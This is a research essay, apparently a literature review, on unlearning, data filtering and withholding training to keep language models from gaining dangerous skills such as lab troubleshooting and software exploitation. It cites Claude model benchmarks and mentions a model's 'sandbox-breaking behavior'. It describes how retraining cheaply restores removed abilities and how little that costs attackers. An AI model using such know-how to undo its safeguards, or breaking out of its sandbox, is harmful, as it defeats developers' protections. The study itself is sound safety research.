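In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) mainly studied resistance to retraining. They trained a model with 300 million weights on English text and on arithmetic with all four operations. The arithmetic included equations such as 36 / 9 = 4 and short word problems about sharing out cookies. They wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

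The researchers first showed that a model can behave as if it lacks a skill while retaining most of what it needs to perform it. They trained a second model on the same kind of data, but without multiplication and division, as an ideal example of a model that had never learned them. They then trained the original model to match the second model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on multiplication and division, the original model recovered the skill much faster because its weights still contained most of what it needed.

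Another model started from random weights and was trained to imitate the ideal one. All three models gave nearly the same outputs, but this one relearned multiplication about as slowly as the ideal model, so the difference in relearning speed had to come from the starting weights.

In practice a developer has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues made a substitute by unlearning. Their most successful method for arithmetic, MaxEnt, trains a model to treat all possible next tokens as equally likely when it sees the forget set. Accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 86.8% to 1.3%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. They then used this model as the teacher of a new one with random weights. This process, called distillation, minimises

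loss = Σ<sub>w</sub> p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

at each position in the text, where p(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next token w, and q(w) is the probability that the student gives to it.

The student is trained on multiplication problems but learns almost nothing from them, because it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities rather than the right answers, and the teacher has been trained to assign every answer the same probability. The student does learn addition, subtraction and English, on which the teacher's outputs are still useful. Any ability to multiply that remains hidden in the teacher's weights can reach the student only if it affects the teacher's outputs.

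To test this, Lee and colleagues retrained the models on multiplication and division for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights, and reported the result from whichever worked best for the attacker. The models that had only gone through unlearning recovered quickly. The distilled ones recovered much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The results were weaker when they used RMU for the unlearning, probably because it had left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations and only 62% on the others.

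The main drawback is the cost. Unlearning arithmetic with MaxEnt took 10 training steps, whereas distillation could take up to 1,000, as many as training the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version that damages the weights instead of replacing them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation from the teacher then repairs the damaged model until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep. A larger α gives more protection but makes the repair take longer. For arithmetic, the protection became meaningful only at an α of about 0.55 or more. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing. It also needed labels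 for only 0.01% of the training data, which may save more work than the reduction in computing, since filtering requires sorting all of the data.

Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the teacher first would add little to their costs. Anyone else would have to spend more than half of what retraining would cost to remove one skill, which is a lot, especially for the largest models.

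The method did less well on hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. It slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between protection and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained the model too briefly, because they distilled it on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. This is plausible, but testing it would require a longer run.

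Distillation also passes on any skill the teacher still shows. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher had almost no reason to use multiplication outside the forget set. But a teacher that refuses to diagnose failed virology experiments would still diagnose failed yeast cultures and faulty printers, and its student could learn to diagnose from those. A large enough student might also rebuild a missing skill from those it had kept, for example by multiplying through repeated addition.

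Making a model match one that never learned the skill may offer less protection as models improve. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without teaching them how to respond to check. The most advanced of these models later learned this with less than 1% of the training data that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps. The further a model had progressed on the rest of chess, the less data it needed. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models were tiny, so a distilled version of a leading model could be much easier to retrain than theirs.

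### What troubleshooting lacks

Coding and arithmetic are unusually convenient skills to remove, partly because data for them is easy to get. Pochinkov and Schoots could download code from GitHub, and Lee and colleagues generated a million arithmetic problems with templates. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that their method works only on a skill that a dataset captures, and Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge the same about theirs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with separate weights for each of several abilities, but this approach also requires data for each ability.

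For troubleshooting, the main difficulty is finding examples that differ from the retain set in the skill and in little else. The number of examples is a smaller obstacle, since MBPP's training set has only 374 problems, about a hundred more than the Virology Capabilities Test. If a developer compared failed PCRs with Wikipedia articles, as Kum and colleagues compared code with Wikipedia, the method would probably pick out the weights for laboratory vocabulary. A better retain set would include successful experiments, which share the vocabulary, and diagnoses of broken machines, which share the reasoning. However, protecting more of this reasoning would leave less of it for the method to remove.

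A good forget set would also need to show how researchers diagnose a failed experiment. Published papers mostly describe the version that worked. Laboratory notebooks record more failures, but often omit the reasons for trying one fix before another. A model could write its own examples, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment, but their search relied on a computer to check which programs were correct.

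Code also contains symbols and indentation that seldom appear in ordinary writing, so a method such as Key Space Detection can recognise it easily. A troubleshooting question about a blank gel is written in ordinary sentences, and it may look much the same whether the DNA comes from a tomato or a dangerous virus. Code's format also makes the coding results harder to interpret, because a method can lower the score by disrupting how the model handles the format while leaving the skill intact. Troubleshooting would be harder to remove, but a low score would be less likely to result from a problem with handling the format.

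A computer can mark thousands of programs or sums in minutes. Xie and colleagues used such scores to choose the forget set and to decide how much of each module to subtract. Lee and colleagues could track an attacker's progress every five steps. Nobody can run a laboratory experiment that often. Another language model could mark written diagnoses against an expert's rubric quickly enough, but it might reward answers that only sound right. Exploiting software is closer to coding, since testers can run an attack in an isolated copy of the software and see whether it works.

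## Keeping a skill from forming during training

In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, two models gave almost the same answers, but the one that had once learned multiplication relearned it much faster. This is a good reason to keep a skill from forming in the first place. If a model never learns to diagnose failed experiments, an attacker has no suppressed ability to restore. The developer also doesn't have to find the weights behind the skill, which may overlap with the weights behind everything else.

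The opposing worry is that a skill can form from text that nobody would think to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recount that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was trained on English documents with only an occasional French phrase, but its developers could still get basic French out of it. Harmless troubleshooting is probably much more common in ordinary text than those French phrases were in GPT-2's training data. Ruis and colleagues found evidence that models learn to reason from many procedural documents, which also suggests that a filter for dangerous subjects would leave plenty to learn from.

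### Filtering whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* is the largest public test of filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without their biology filter. They built the filter's blocklist by having another language model extract technical terms from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. The strictest version of the filter used only the blocklist and dropped every document it caught, 8.4% of those in the main training phase. A milder version also used a classifier in a shorter final phase, to keep documents that the blocklist had caught by mistake. Even running both the blocklist and the classifier on all the data would have added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

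| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, robust multiple-choice questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answer options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but on the multiple-choice questions they kept at least half of the original model's advantage over guessing. General ability hardly changed. The milder filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so it probably doesn't reflect a general improvement.

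O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the biology papers they had missed, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They found that filtering resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as the best methods applied after training. They also retrained models on Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals for dangerous text, but it didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores. An equivalent test for a skill would retrain the model on harmless troubleshooting, which Wikipedia articles seldom contain.

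The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model.

It isn't clear that these models lost any skill. WMDP's biology questions mostly test facts, and the filtered models could still use a relevant passage when given one. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passage, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both retrained and given a passage.

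O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a supplied passage may not matter much, because a user who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. This is right if the user lacks information. But if the user lacks skill, a search tool gives the filtered model the facts it needs to apply its own skill for the user. The experiment can't settle which is true, because the models had no training in conversation and O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding to their training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP. A model that weak may never have been able to troubleshoot.

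Some evidence suggests that filtering doesn't work for everything. Other researchers have filtered toxic text from training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on the filtered data wasn't consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour than an unfiltered one. This fits their suspicion that filtering suits precise knowledge better than general tendencies. Troubleshooting draws on both precise facts and general habits of reasoning, so it falls somewhere between the two.

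### Confining what the model learns

Filtering has to classify every document correctly, because the model trains as usual on anything it misses. Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, is designed to tolerate some mistakes. It is a variant of gradient routing, an earlier technique for steering what a model learns from chosen text into chosen weights. A small reserved part of the network learns from text labelled as the unwanted subject, and the developer deletes that part after training. SGTM confines these updates to the reserved part by calculating them for all the weights as usual, then setting them to zero everywhere else. Text labelled safe trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, and unlabelled text changes both. Earlier gradient routing blocked the error signals as they passed back through the network, which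 also altered the updates to other weights and let the rest of the network learn some of the unwanted subject.

Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. They labelled a random tenth of the remaining text as safe and left the rest unlabelled. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and one with a strict filter, which also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

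At the same level of error on general subjects, the SGTM model made larger errors on biology than either filtered model. It needed about 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology, the SGTM model took 350 steps to catch up with an unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, the weakly filtered model took 325, and the RMU model took only 50.

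The strict filter dropped three more fields, which removed biology in articles on medicine and chemistry. The model learned less biology as a result, but it also did worse in those neighbouring fields because it had never read about them. For those fields, the weak filter struck a better balance between removing biology and preserving other knowledge. The strict filter lengthened the retraining by 25 steps, or about 8%. SGTM kept some of the knowledge in those fields that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from them than the model with the weak filter did.

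The tolerance for missing labels is clearest in a simpler experiment, which aimed to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. A fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, a leak of less than 1%. Once the reserved weights had specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights, as labelled Spanish did. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

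The same tendency could cause problems when the skill is troubleshooting. Suppose a developer labels diagnoses of failed virology experiments as unwanted. Training on unlabelled diagnoses of failed yeast cultures may then also change mainly the reserved weights, and deleting those weights would remove the harmless skill along with the dangerous one. Or the model may learn to diagnose yeast cultures with the rest of the network, and keep enough skill there to diagnose the virology experiments too. The Spanish experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because Spanish has its own vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text, so even the biology experiment doesn't show what the models could no longer do.

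### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if only one sentence on it is a problem. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, and they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. In one version, medical tokens stay in the input, but the model is never trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces the medical tokens, which removes them from the input too.

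To label individual tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal numbers into features that people can describe, such as "references to health". They found about 600 medical features in an existing model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it sat next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule labels whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels, because running the autoencoder over all the training data would have taken too much compute.

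They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as

compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, blanking out medical tokens caused a slowdown by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The slowdown grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the token-filtered models gave far fewer correct answers to everyday health questions. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and did not visibly reduce it in other subjects.

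This trend is encouraging, since the models that matter most are much larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that it might reverse, because a capable enough model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text compensated for this in larger models, but somewhat weakened everything else they learned.

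The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how far behind the filtered model is, not how hard it is to catch up. An attacker doesn't have to start from random weights, because the filtered model has already learned English and biology. In Rathi and Radford's retraining test, the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much medical text to recover as one treated with RMU, which is a useful margin but much smaller than 7,000.

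### Training against the subject

Filtering removes text from the training data but gives the model no signal to avoid what that text would have taught. O'Brien and colleagues tried to add such a signal by mixing in documents with false biology, but this often raised their filtered models' scores on WMDP. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject without teaching them any consistent false beliefs.

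Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use a more direct method. They ranked the documents in a training set by medical content and dropped the most medical 20% of the text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step in reverse on documents from the top 5% of the ranking. Each reverse step makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and the ordinary steps that follow repair much of the damage to its performance on other subjects. Simple reverse training worked better than the six other, more elaborate methods they tried for pushing the model away from medicine.

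The table shows how many tokens from medical papers each model had to retrain on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

| Model size | Document filter | Document filter, then RMU | Token filter | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
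| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, teaching the blocked skill took 20 times as much text with DETER as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. But those two million tokens are only 0.01% of the pre-training data, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that a small amount of text was enough to defeat every method.

The figures for filtering look suspiciously low. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which can hardly teach a model the medicine in a fifth of its training data. The filtered model may have already learned much of it from the documents that remained, or predicting medical papers may get easier as soon as a model picks up how people write them. The results on medical questions give some support to the second explanation. The largest DETER model still answered them worse than the filtered one after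 Glarou and Jaggi had extended the retraining well past the point where both could predict the papers. The resistance that matters may therefore be greater than the table suggests, for both filtering and DETER.

The damage stayed mostly within medicine. In the largest DETER model, the error on correct answers rose by 4.09 for medical questions, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects, compared with 1.27, 0.44 and 0.03 for filtering alone. However, a mistaken label does more harm with this method than with ordinary filtering, because the developer may train the model against useful text as well as withholding it.

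DETER would probably work less well on a skill. If a developer trained a model in reverse on diagnoses of failed virology experiments, the ordinary training steps would still include diagnoses of failed yeast cultures and crashed programs. These rely on much of the same reasoning, so they would keep restoring it, and the model would mostly lose only its knowledge of virology. Removing the harmless diagnoses as well would avoid this, but the model would then lose the legitimate skill too.

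### Viral proteins

Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting hidden ones. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a standard collection of proteins. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1%.

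One of their tests asked the models to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins filtered out, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. Filtering therefore seems to have a stronger effect in larger models because the unfiltered model improves more with size, as Rathi and Radford also found for medicine. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. For several other families, the effect was small or uncertain.

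Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance almost completely. For the largest model this took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> calculations), which would cost less than $80. The original training took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, so the further training used less than half a per cent as much compute. Larger models needed more compute, but most of the relevant sequences are public, so a shortage of data would not stop an attacker.

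This filter removed the model's ability to recognise plausible viral protein sequences, which is similar to Polanyi's example of recognising a face. The ability isn't a fact or a list of facts, because nobody could write it down in a sentence and it applies to proteins the model has never seen. It also isn't a skill in the ordinary sense, because the model doesn't plan, interpret results or choose what to try next, as someone with a laboratory skill does.

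The ability also depended heavily on the particular data. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld some viral families, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, so they couldn't make up for the missing data by learning from related viruses. If troubleshooting depended on particular data in the same way, filtering out dangerous subjects would remove most of the dangerous part of the skill. However, harmless data did restore some of the ability. Training a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations in one benchmark and 33% in another, though the unfiltered model improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

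### Labelling text for a skill

Viral proteins are also unusually easy to label, because public databases record which organism each one comes from. The labels in the other experiments were less reliable, but they still described what a text was about. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier, which finds tokens related to medical knowledge, is a substitute for an ideal filter that would find the tokens that make a model better at medicine. It may miss some of those tokens.

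The difference matters much more for troubleshooting. For example, when someone on a home-brewing forum says their beer has stopped fermenting, another brewer might suggest measuring the remaining sugar first, then warming the vessel before adding more yeast, and explain what each result would mean. No biosecurity classifier would flag this exchange, and none should. But it teaches a model to rule out causes one at a time, which is the same skill it needs to work out why a lab gel is blank or why nothing grew on a culture plate.

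A developer could label text by its form, marking every passage where someone works out why something failed. This is probably feasible. Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels did only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, so another language model could supply the labels. But the filter would remove too much, because explanations of failure appear in every experimental science and in medicine, engineering and programming. The strict Wikipedia filter did visible damage by dropping three fields next to biology, and this one would remove text from nearly every scientific and technical field.

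Marking only passages that combine the form with the dangerous subject, such as diagnoses of failed work with dangerous pathogens, would have much smaller drawbacks. The model would still learn from the brewing forum how to reason about failures. It would miss experience specific to those pathogens, including unusual causes of failure that general reasoning might not suggest. That experience could be worth removing, particularly if little of it is available elsewhere, but removing it is closer to removing facts than to removing the skill.

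Rathi and Radford suggest a third approach, filtering text by its measured influence on an ability. With a good set of troubleshooting problems, a developer could estimate which documents make a model better at solving them, using the kind of influence scores that Ruis and colleagues calculated. The scores might show that brewing forums matter more than virology papers. The developer would still have to decide what to do about those documents, since the most influential ones could well be those that make the model useful to honest scientists.

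A developer could test how much troubleshooting skill depends on passages that diagnose failures by training two models, one with those passages and one without, and comparing how well they troubleshoot laboratory techniques that neither has seen. The main obstacle is the cost of training both. Rathi and Radford found that models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights were too weak for their medical questions to show whether filtering had worked, and troubleshooting may need a much larger model.

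A developer can leave practice tasks for a dangerous skill out of post-training, as Anthropic chose to do with cyber tasks. This avoids much of the labelling problem, because the developer knows which tasks it has set, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from the text it was trained on.

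## Weakening software exploitation while keeping defensive coding

Anthropic's work on its Claude models is the most prominent attempt to leave practice in a dangerous skill out of training. During 2026 the company tried to keep some of these models weak at exploitation while making them better at ordinary programming. Its test results show roughly whether the two aims are compatible.

### The steps that attack and defence share

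Suppose a photo viewer crashes whenever it opens a certain damaged file. An attacker and a defender would both have to find the flaw behind the crash, perhaps by reading the program's code, and work out whether an outsider could trigger it and how much harm that could do. The attacker would then exploit the flaw, for example with a picture that makes the viewer run the attacker's instructions, while the defender would repair the code and check that the repair works.

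Attackers and defenders both have to find flaws and judge them, defenders to decide which to fix first and attackers to decide which are worth the effort. Exploiting flaws mostly helps attackers, but defenders also need exploits to prove that a flaw is serious when that is in doubt, and for penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission. Repairing flaws mostly helps defenders, although a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was.

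Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, sorts security requests along similar lines. It classes finding flaws as "dual use" because harmless uses are common, and developing exploits as "high risk dual use". If a developer could weaken only a model's ability to exploit flaws, defenders would keep most of what they need. But exploiting a flaw and repairing it both require a good understanding of how the program works.

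### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, a developer can produce a model that is very good at exploitation without trying to.

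Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.6, much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each asking a model to reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a short description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of them and Opus 4.6 on 67%. Another test uses 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in a version of Firefox whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed. The model has to turn one of them into a working attack on part of the browser, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of 250 attempts.

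The 70.8% figure makes the skill look broader than it was, because nearly every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models, and Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better than it had with them included. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's testers suspected that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the two flaws as the most promising but couldn't turn them into attacks, so it wasted effort on them. If they are right, Sonnet 4.6 could judge flaws better than it could exploit them, which is some evidence that the two abilities don't always go together, though a few transcripts can't establish this.

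The British government's AI Security Institute also found Mythos Preview more capable than earlier models. Anthropic withheld it from general release, largely because of these abilities, and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

About a week later, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public. Anthropic wrote that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning the model's cyber abilities, but did not describe the methods. The Opus 4.7 scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 4.8, and were all measured with the external safeguards switched off.

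| Model | CyberGym | Firefox, full exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 67% | 2 in several hundred earlier attempts |
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 1.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 70.8% |

Opus 4.6's CyberGym score comes from an earlier round of testing than Opus 4.7's. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same in both rounds, so the comparison is probably fair.

Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws, and Anthropic describes it as a notable improvement in software engineering. But it produced only three full exploits in 250 attempts. A successful effort to weaken exploitation alone would give results like these. However, Opus 4.6 could hardly exploit anything either, so an ordinary successor might have scored the same. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the effort to reduce its cyber abilities could help separate these explanations, but Anthropic has not published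 such a comparison.

### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Anthropic described a simpler approach for its next two Opus models. In the Opus 5 announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the company says that it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks and that it did the same with Opus 4.8. It says Opus 5 is close to a newer model, Mythos 5, at finding flaws but substantially behind it at exploiting them.

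Most of the evidence for that gap comes from a test that Anthropic built from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to see whether they break. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes about 830 targets from 228 software projects. For each target, the model gets a fully patched program and a place to start, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash that affects the program's memory, 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next, and an intermediate score for partial control. The table combines these results with those from the Firefox test.

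| Model | OSS-Fuzz, any score | OSS-Fuzz, full score | Firefox, partial or full | Firefox, full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 targets | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | none | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 targets | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 87.2% | 52.4% |

Quartz (2026) reported the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as 4 successes against 13. Both numbers are tiny parts of 830, so full exploits were rare for either model. A better measure of the gap between finding and exploiting is

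completion rate = targets with a full exploit / targets with any score

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 finished about 0.6% of targets (4 of roughly 659) and Mythos 5 finished 2.0% (13 of roughly 664). On the Firefox test, Opus 5 completed 60% of the attempts in which it made any progress, and Mythos 5 completed 98%. The two models began about equally well on both tests, but Opus 5 was much less likely to finish.

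A third test, ExploitBench, shows the same pattern. It uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and awards up to 16 marks for progress towards a full exploit. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 marks and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80, a difference of 6%, but Opus 5 produced 25% fewer complete exploits (99 against 132). The testing software prompted Opus 5 to keep trying each time it stopped, which raised its average by only about half a mark, to 10.14, so it didn't fall behind simply by giving up early.

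### How much the results say about separation

These results suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate abilities, since models that find flaws equally well can differ in how well they exploit them. Opus 5 also isn't a weak programmer in general. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the model has the best results of any model on some coding tests. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap in exploitation as a deliberate result of the training it left out, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributes the gap partly to that omission.

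The evidence for the gap is uneven. If the two models were equally good at exploitation, a split at least as lopsided as 4 to 13 would happen about one time in twenty. The Firefox result is much less likely to be due to chance, but if successful attempts still depend on a few flaws, it may show only that Opus 5 has trouble with those flaws.

The Firefox test also doesn't measure how well a model finds flaws, because Anthropic supplies the crashes. A model earns a partial score by gaining some control over the program, which is already part of exploitation, so the similar rates of partial success don't support Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The test instead compares the early stages of exploitation with the late ones. Only the OSS-Fuzz test requires the model to find a flaw without being told about one.

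Even there, the two models may look equal only because the remaining targets are too hard for either. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all scored on between 76% and 80% of the targets. The gap was wider in a later test of different models, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, while Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, missing nearly twice as many. The Mythos models may therefore also be better at finding flaws when the test is hard enough to show a difference.

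A small difference in general reliability could also produce the gap. Suppose that making a program crash takes one step and a full exploit takes 40, and that one model gets each step right 98% of the time and the other 95% (all invented figures):

0.98<sup>40</sup> ≈ 45%  0.95<sup>40</sup> ≈ 13%

The two models would seem almost equally good at finding flaws, but the first would complete more than three times as many exploits. Neither would need any special knowledge of attacks. Opus 5's strong coding results are evidence against this being the whole explanation, since difficult programming also takes many steps. But Anthropic sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, so Opus 5 may well be smaller than Mythos 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists Opus 5's size, architecture and training methods as undisclosed.

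Mythos Preview is the hardest case to explain if withholding practice caused Opus 5's weakness at exploitation. On OSS-Fuzz, it found slightly fewer flaws than Opus 5 but produced three times as many full exploits. If it also had no security training, leaving such training out isn't enough to keep a model weak at exploitation. Anthropic may have been stricter with Opus 5, removing ordinary programming exercises that involve security from its training but leaving them in for Mythos Preview. Otherwise, the difference probably comes from something more general, such as size.

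The comparison with Mythos 5 is also evidence about the effect of practice only if Mythos 5 had more practice than Opus 5. A developer could settle the question by training the same model with and without cyber tasks, then testing both versions at finding, judging, exploiting and repairing flaws. If only the exploitation score differed, that would be strong evidence that exploitation can be separated from the other three skills.

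Refusals could also explain some of Opus 5's shortfall. Anthropic switched off the external safeguards for these tests, but the model may have kept its trained tendency to refuse. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, it cooperated with misuse less than any other model. Even a few refusals could account for part of the gap between 4 targets and 13.

### How long the weakness lasted

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 came out less than two months apart, and Anthropic avoided cyber training for both. In that time, the rate of full exploits on the Firefox test rose from 8.8% to 52.4%, and the number on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to general capability improvements. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview had in the spring (10.14 marks against 9.90), although it remained behind on full exploits in the other two tests. Avoiding cyber training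 seems to have delayed the skill at best, so a developer who wanted to keep exploitation at the level of Opus 4.8 would have needed to do more.

The kind of attack a model would have to carry out also matters. The AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks and told Anthropic that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. On a second, better-protected network, it got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not complete the attack on the third network, a simulated industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview had completed.

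These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which an attacker can exploit without developing a new attack on a well-defended browser. Opus 5's lag on the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests may therefore offer little protection to a small company with poor security. No defenders responded to the attack in the simulations, and Opus 5 started with access to the network, so the results don't show that it could attack a well-run organisation.

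CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, also tests multi-stage attacks, but its networks include monitoring that responds to the attacker. On nine of its challenges, Mythos 5 succeeded 47.0% of the time, Opus 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 24.4%. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may be larger here because the model has to recover when something goes wrong. But with only nine challenges, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

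By the autumn, Anthropic had a model that could do considerably more. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, describes five attacks that an internal research model developed against widely used software, including Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Several linked flaws so that each one got the attack past a defence that had limited the one before. To link flaws, an attacker must judge what each would make possible in combination with others, so judging flaws and exploiting them are hard to separate in these attacks. Anthropic had reported the flaws to the companies and organisations responsible for the software, many of which had issued fixes. The attacks show what the strongest models can do, but not whether a developer could have kept the skill out of that model.

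The two rediscovery scores for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 measure only whether a model finds known flaws, so they also don't show whether the newer Opus model is still behind at exploitation.

Withholding practice at writing exploits would be a fragile defence for an open-weight model, even if it worked at first. A computer can usually check whether an exploit succeeds, so a person with the weights could give the model the missing practice automatically. Public collections of suitable problems already exist. ExploitGym, a benchmark built by several universities and AI companies, contains 869 real flaws. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so it can more safely rely on Claude being weak at exploitation, as long as no one steals the weights.

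### Unlearning offensive knowledge

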